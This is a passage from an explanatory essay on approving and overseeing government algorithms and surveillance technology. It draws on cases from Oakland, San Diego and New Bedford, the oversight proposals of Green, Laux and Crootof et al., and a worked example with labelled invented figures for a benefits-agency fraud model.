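Some problems are discovered only once a system is running. Mountain View, California, ended its Flock contract after an audit found that federal agencies could access the city's camera data without the police department's knowledge, according to Local News Matters' *Oakland City Council votes to expand police camera network* (2025). In New Bedford, Massachusetts, a police review found that an officer had allegedly used the cameras to track her ex-girlfriend. In August 2026 the New Bedford council voted unanimously to ask that all 20 cameras be removed or covered while officials worked out how to regulate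 them, according to GBH's *Flock cameras may not be worth the civil liberties trade-off* (2026).

### The time and expertise that approval takes

San Diego's 2022 ordinance covered existing technology as well as new purchases. *San Diego's surveillance tech ordinance receives approval* (Wray, 2022) reports that staff had to hold community meetings and write an impact report and a use policy for each technology. A privacy board would then review the technology before the council voted.

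The City of San Diego had one year to review about 400 existing technologies, or nearly eight a week. KPBS (2024) reported that many had not begun the process as the deadline approached, and that the council allowed three more years. Other amendments followed, largely at the urging of the mayor, who argued that the law was too broad and hampered the city's work.

Green's proposal would avoid some of this overload because it covers only high-stakes uses. A city could also begin with new systems, then review the old ones, starting with those that could do the most harm. The digital rights group EFF recommends a specialist body to advise elected officials, since many of them can't assess the technology on their own. The work would still cost money, and an agency that can't afford to test a high-stakes system probably can't afford to monitor it either.

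### When a council overrules its advisers

Oakland, California, has an advisory body of this kind. By law, councillors can approve a technology only if they find that its benefits outweigh its costs, that the proposal protects civil rights, and that no alternative could achieve the same aim at a lower cost.

In October 2025 Oakland's Privacy Advisory Commission voted 4–2 against a police plan to expand the city's Flock cameras, according to Piedmont Exedra. The following month a council committee split 2–2 after more than 100 people had signed up to speak, most of them opposed (Oakland North, *Under pressure from residents, Oakland council committee backs off plate-reader contract*, 2025). In December the full council approved the plan, with only one councillor named as voting against. Two commissioners had resigned, frustrated that elected officials kept overriding their concerns, Hoodline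 (2025) reported.

The council was entitled to weigh the evidence differently. Police pointed to a 42 per cent fall in vehicle theft, though a one-year fall can't show that cameras caused it. Hours of public argument are also more than a formality. But anyone judging an approval scheme should ask how often the deciding body has refused or changed a proposal, and whether it has to answer its advisers' objections in writing.

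The commission has continued to check the cameras since losing the vote. In June 2026 it reviewed the police department's annual report on them, according to the Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission's *July 2 Privacy Advisory Commission Agenda* (2026). That review is closer to accountability in Bovens's sense than the original vote was, because it concerns what the police had done.

Approval can also fail because the people voting don't know what they are approving, as happened with Robodebt. A law that requires approval should therefore cancel any approval that an agency obtained by leaving out important facts.

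### The risk of blocking a better system

Lobel (2024), in *Automation Rights*, finds it puzzling that lawmakers insist on a human in the loop despite significant evidence that automation works well in health care, transport and other high-stakes fields. The same objection applies to advance approval. If a fraud model makes fewer mistakes than caseworkers, each month that hearings delay its use leaves more people wrongly accused.

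Under Green's scheme, a trustworthy algorithm can make most or all of the decisions that need little discretion, and too much human involvement could make those decisions worse. An agency that rejects an algorithm could still change its old methods by retraining staff or revising the rules they apply.

These replies leave an imbalance in the proposal. It requires evidence that the algorithm works before use, but the existing human process may never have been tested. The agency can correct this by testing its staff on the same cases as the algorithm and including both results in its report.

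### Laux's institutionalised distrust

In *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, Laux (2023) proposes keeping human overseers but designing institutions on the assumption that the overseers will sometimes fail. The idea comes from the sociologist Piotr Sztompka, who argued that democracies earn trust by building distrust into their institutions, for example through regular elections and independent courts.

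Caseworkers, auditors and appeal bodies may all lack competence or have bad incentives, and Laux proposes six principles to deal with this:

- Justification: the agency shows, preferably by testing them, that its overseers are competent.
- Periodical mandates: auditors rotate, so that they don't depend on one client for repeat business.
- Collective decisions: several people decide together, which makes it harder for one person's bias or self-interest to determine the result.
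- Limited competence of institutions: no single oversight body accumulates too much power, and others can check its work.
- Justiciability and accountability: people can appeal, and may be able to sue an overseer who was negligent.
- Transparency: the agency publishes how oversight works, how well overseers performed in tests, and whether they used AI themselves.

The principles can conflict. An auditor who has to move on after two years has less time to learn how a complicated system works. Laux expects all six to improve incentives, but is much less sure of their effect on competence.

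Collective decisions also depend on the voting rule. Each caseworker at the benefits agency clears 40 per cent of wrong flags and 5 per cent of correct ones. If three caseworkers judged every flag independently and the majority decided, they would clear only 35 per cent of wrong flags, because each caseworker misses more than half. If a single objection were enough to clear a flag, they would clear 78 per cent of wrong flags, but also 14 per cent of correct ones.

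Laux supports Green's demand for evidence where there is a clear measure of success, such as avoiding injuries. Fairness is harder to test because people first have to agree on what a fair result is, and a written justification could make the answer look more certain than it is. On the Oxford Internet Institute's *The Human Interface* podcast, Laux said that ideally researchers would test every oversight policy before anyone trusted it. He conceded that this is slow and costly compared with using a checklist.

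The six principles give more guidance on how to check overseers than on when to reject a system. For Laux, oversight exists to keep technology under human control, so evidence that people perform poorly is a reason to support and check them, not to remove them.

### Regulating the person and the machine together

*Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) argues that lawmakers who add a person to an algorithmic system must state what that person is there to do, and then regulate the person, the machine and the organisation as one system. It identifies nine roles for the person, which the table applies to the benefits agency. It takes no side on whether a person or an algorithm should decide.

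| Role | What the caseworker is there to do | What the role requires |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Catch wrong or biased flags | Time, other evidence and power to change the result |
| Resilience | Take over when the model breaks down | Practice at working without it |
| Justificatory | Give the claimant reasons | Knowledge of why the model flagged her |
| Dignitary | Treat the claimant as a person | A chance to hear her side |
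| Accountability | Answer for the decision | Real control over it |
| Stand-in | Show that the agency has done something | Only to be present |
| Friction | Slow the process down | A limit on the number of cases |
| Warm body | Keep a job | Only to be present |
| Interface | Help claimants deal with the system | Ability to explain it in plain language |

One person can have several roles, and an agency may present one as another. Staff who want to protect their jobs, for example, might argue that they are needed to catch errors. If the agency has to name the role, a council knows what to test. The council would measure a corrective reviewer by the errors they catch, but that figure would be weak evidence of whether claimants felt listened to.

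American safety regulators already examine people and machines together. Railway rules require designers of automatic train controls to allow for operators' limited memory and attention, and to ensure that the system gives timely feedback on what it is doing and why. Companies must also record how they expect people to perform, so that they can later compare those expectations with what happens in practice. After the Three Mile Island accident, nuclear regulators began requiring certain applicants to show that their control rooms were designed around human abilities.

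A test of the software alone can miss pressures from the organisation or the law. Crootof and colleagues describe an algorithm that many American states require doctors to consult before they prescribe opioids. Its developer insists that the doctor's judgement comes first, but a doctor who prescribes to a patient with a high risk score may face prosecution. The doctor therefore has a strong reason not to disagree with the algorithm, despite having the authority to do so.

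Rules this detailed are expensive. They are also better suited to railways and reactors, where regulators can count deaths and injuries, than to decisions about fairness or dignity. Crootof and colleagues accept that making a reviewer effective may not be worth the expense, and that audits, performance standards or a right to contest decisions will sometimes work better.

All three proposals reject the idea that just assigning someone to watch a system makes it safe. They hold the people who design and run the arrangement responsible, as well as the reviewer. They differ mainly in what they would have a council do. Green would let it refuse the system, Laux would have it build checks around the overseers, and Crootof and colleagues would have it ask what the overseers are for.

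### Comparing staff, the system and both together

Suppose the benefits agency had applied for approval before it used its fraud model. It has investigators determine which of 10,000 past claims that the model has never processed were fraudulent, and they find 1,000. The agency then has one group of caseworkers judge the claims without the model, runs the model by itself, and has a second group review the model's flags. The figures are invented.

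| | Honest people accused | Frauds missed | Share of accusations that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff alone | 240 | 450 | 30% |
| System alone | 300 | 300 | 30% |
| System with staff review | 180 | 335 | 21% |

Caseworker review is worthwhile here. Compared with the system alone, it spares 120 honest people from a wrong accusation but misses 35 more frauds. The agency would be better off without the caseworkers only if it considered a missed fraud more than three times as bad as a wrong accusation.

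The result depends on *p*, the share of flags that are wrong. Caseworkers correct 0.40 × *p* of all flags and wrongly overturn 0.05 × (1 − *p*), so they reduce the total number of errors only if *p* is above about 11 per cent. If the provider improved the model until only 40 of every 1,000 flags were wrong, the same caseworkers, working just as carefully, would clear 16 honest people and 48 fraudsters. Review would then add errors overall, although a council that considered a wrong accusation more than three times as bad as a missed fraud could still justify keeping the review.

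Rushed review is harder to defend, because caseworkers who clear wrong and correct flags at the same rate do no better than chance.

A test on old cases has limits. Caseworkers may take more care when they know somebody is measuring them, and they can't call a claimant about a payment from three years ago. The agency could follow the test with a trial in which the model flags current claims but no payment stops because of a flag.

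### What the approval should say

With review, the system makes fewer errors of both kinds than staff alone, so refusing it outright would leave claimants worse off. But about one accusation in five would still be wrong. A council could reasonably approve a narrower use. A flag would let a caseworker ask for evidence, but the payment would continue until the caseworker had considered the reply.

The approval should also specify an appeal route. Each decision letter would say that a model flagged the claim, state the facts that counted against the claimant, and name an independent tribunal that hears appeals. Payments would continue during the appeal. The agency would report the appeal results to the council, along with the number of people who did not appeal, so that nobody took a lack of appeals as evidence that the decisions were accurate.

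A stopping rule sets when the agency must suspend the model. Every three months, someone independent of the fraud team would recheck 400 randomly chosen accusations. If more than 100 were wrong, the agency would have to stop using the model until the council voted again. Based on the earlier test, about 85 would be wrong, and asking claimants for evidence should lower that number. Even if it didn't, chance alone would trigger the rule in only about one year in eight.

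Finally, the approval needs an audit date and an expiry date. An auditor chosen by the council would report after 12 months on the model, the caseworkers and the treatment of different groups. The approval would end after 18 months unless the council renewed it, so the agency would have to justify the system again using results from its actual use. The agency would also have to keep enough caseworkers in practice at investigating claims without the model, so that investigations could continue if the council let the approval expire.
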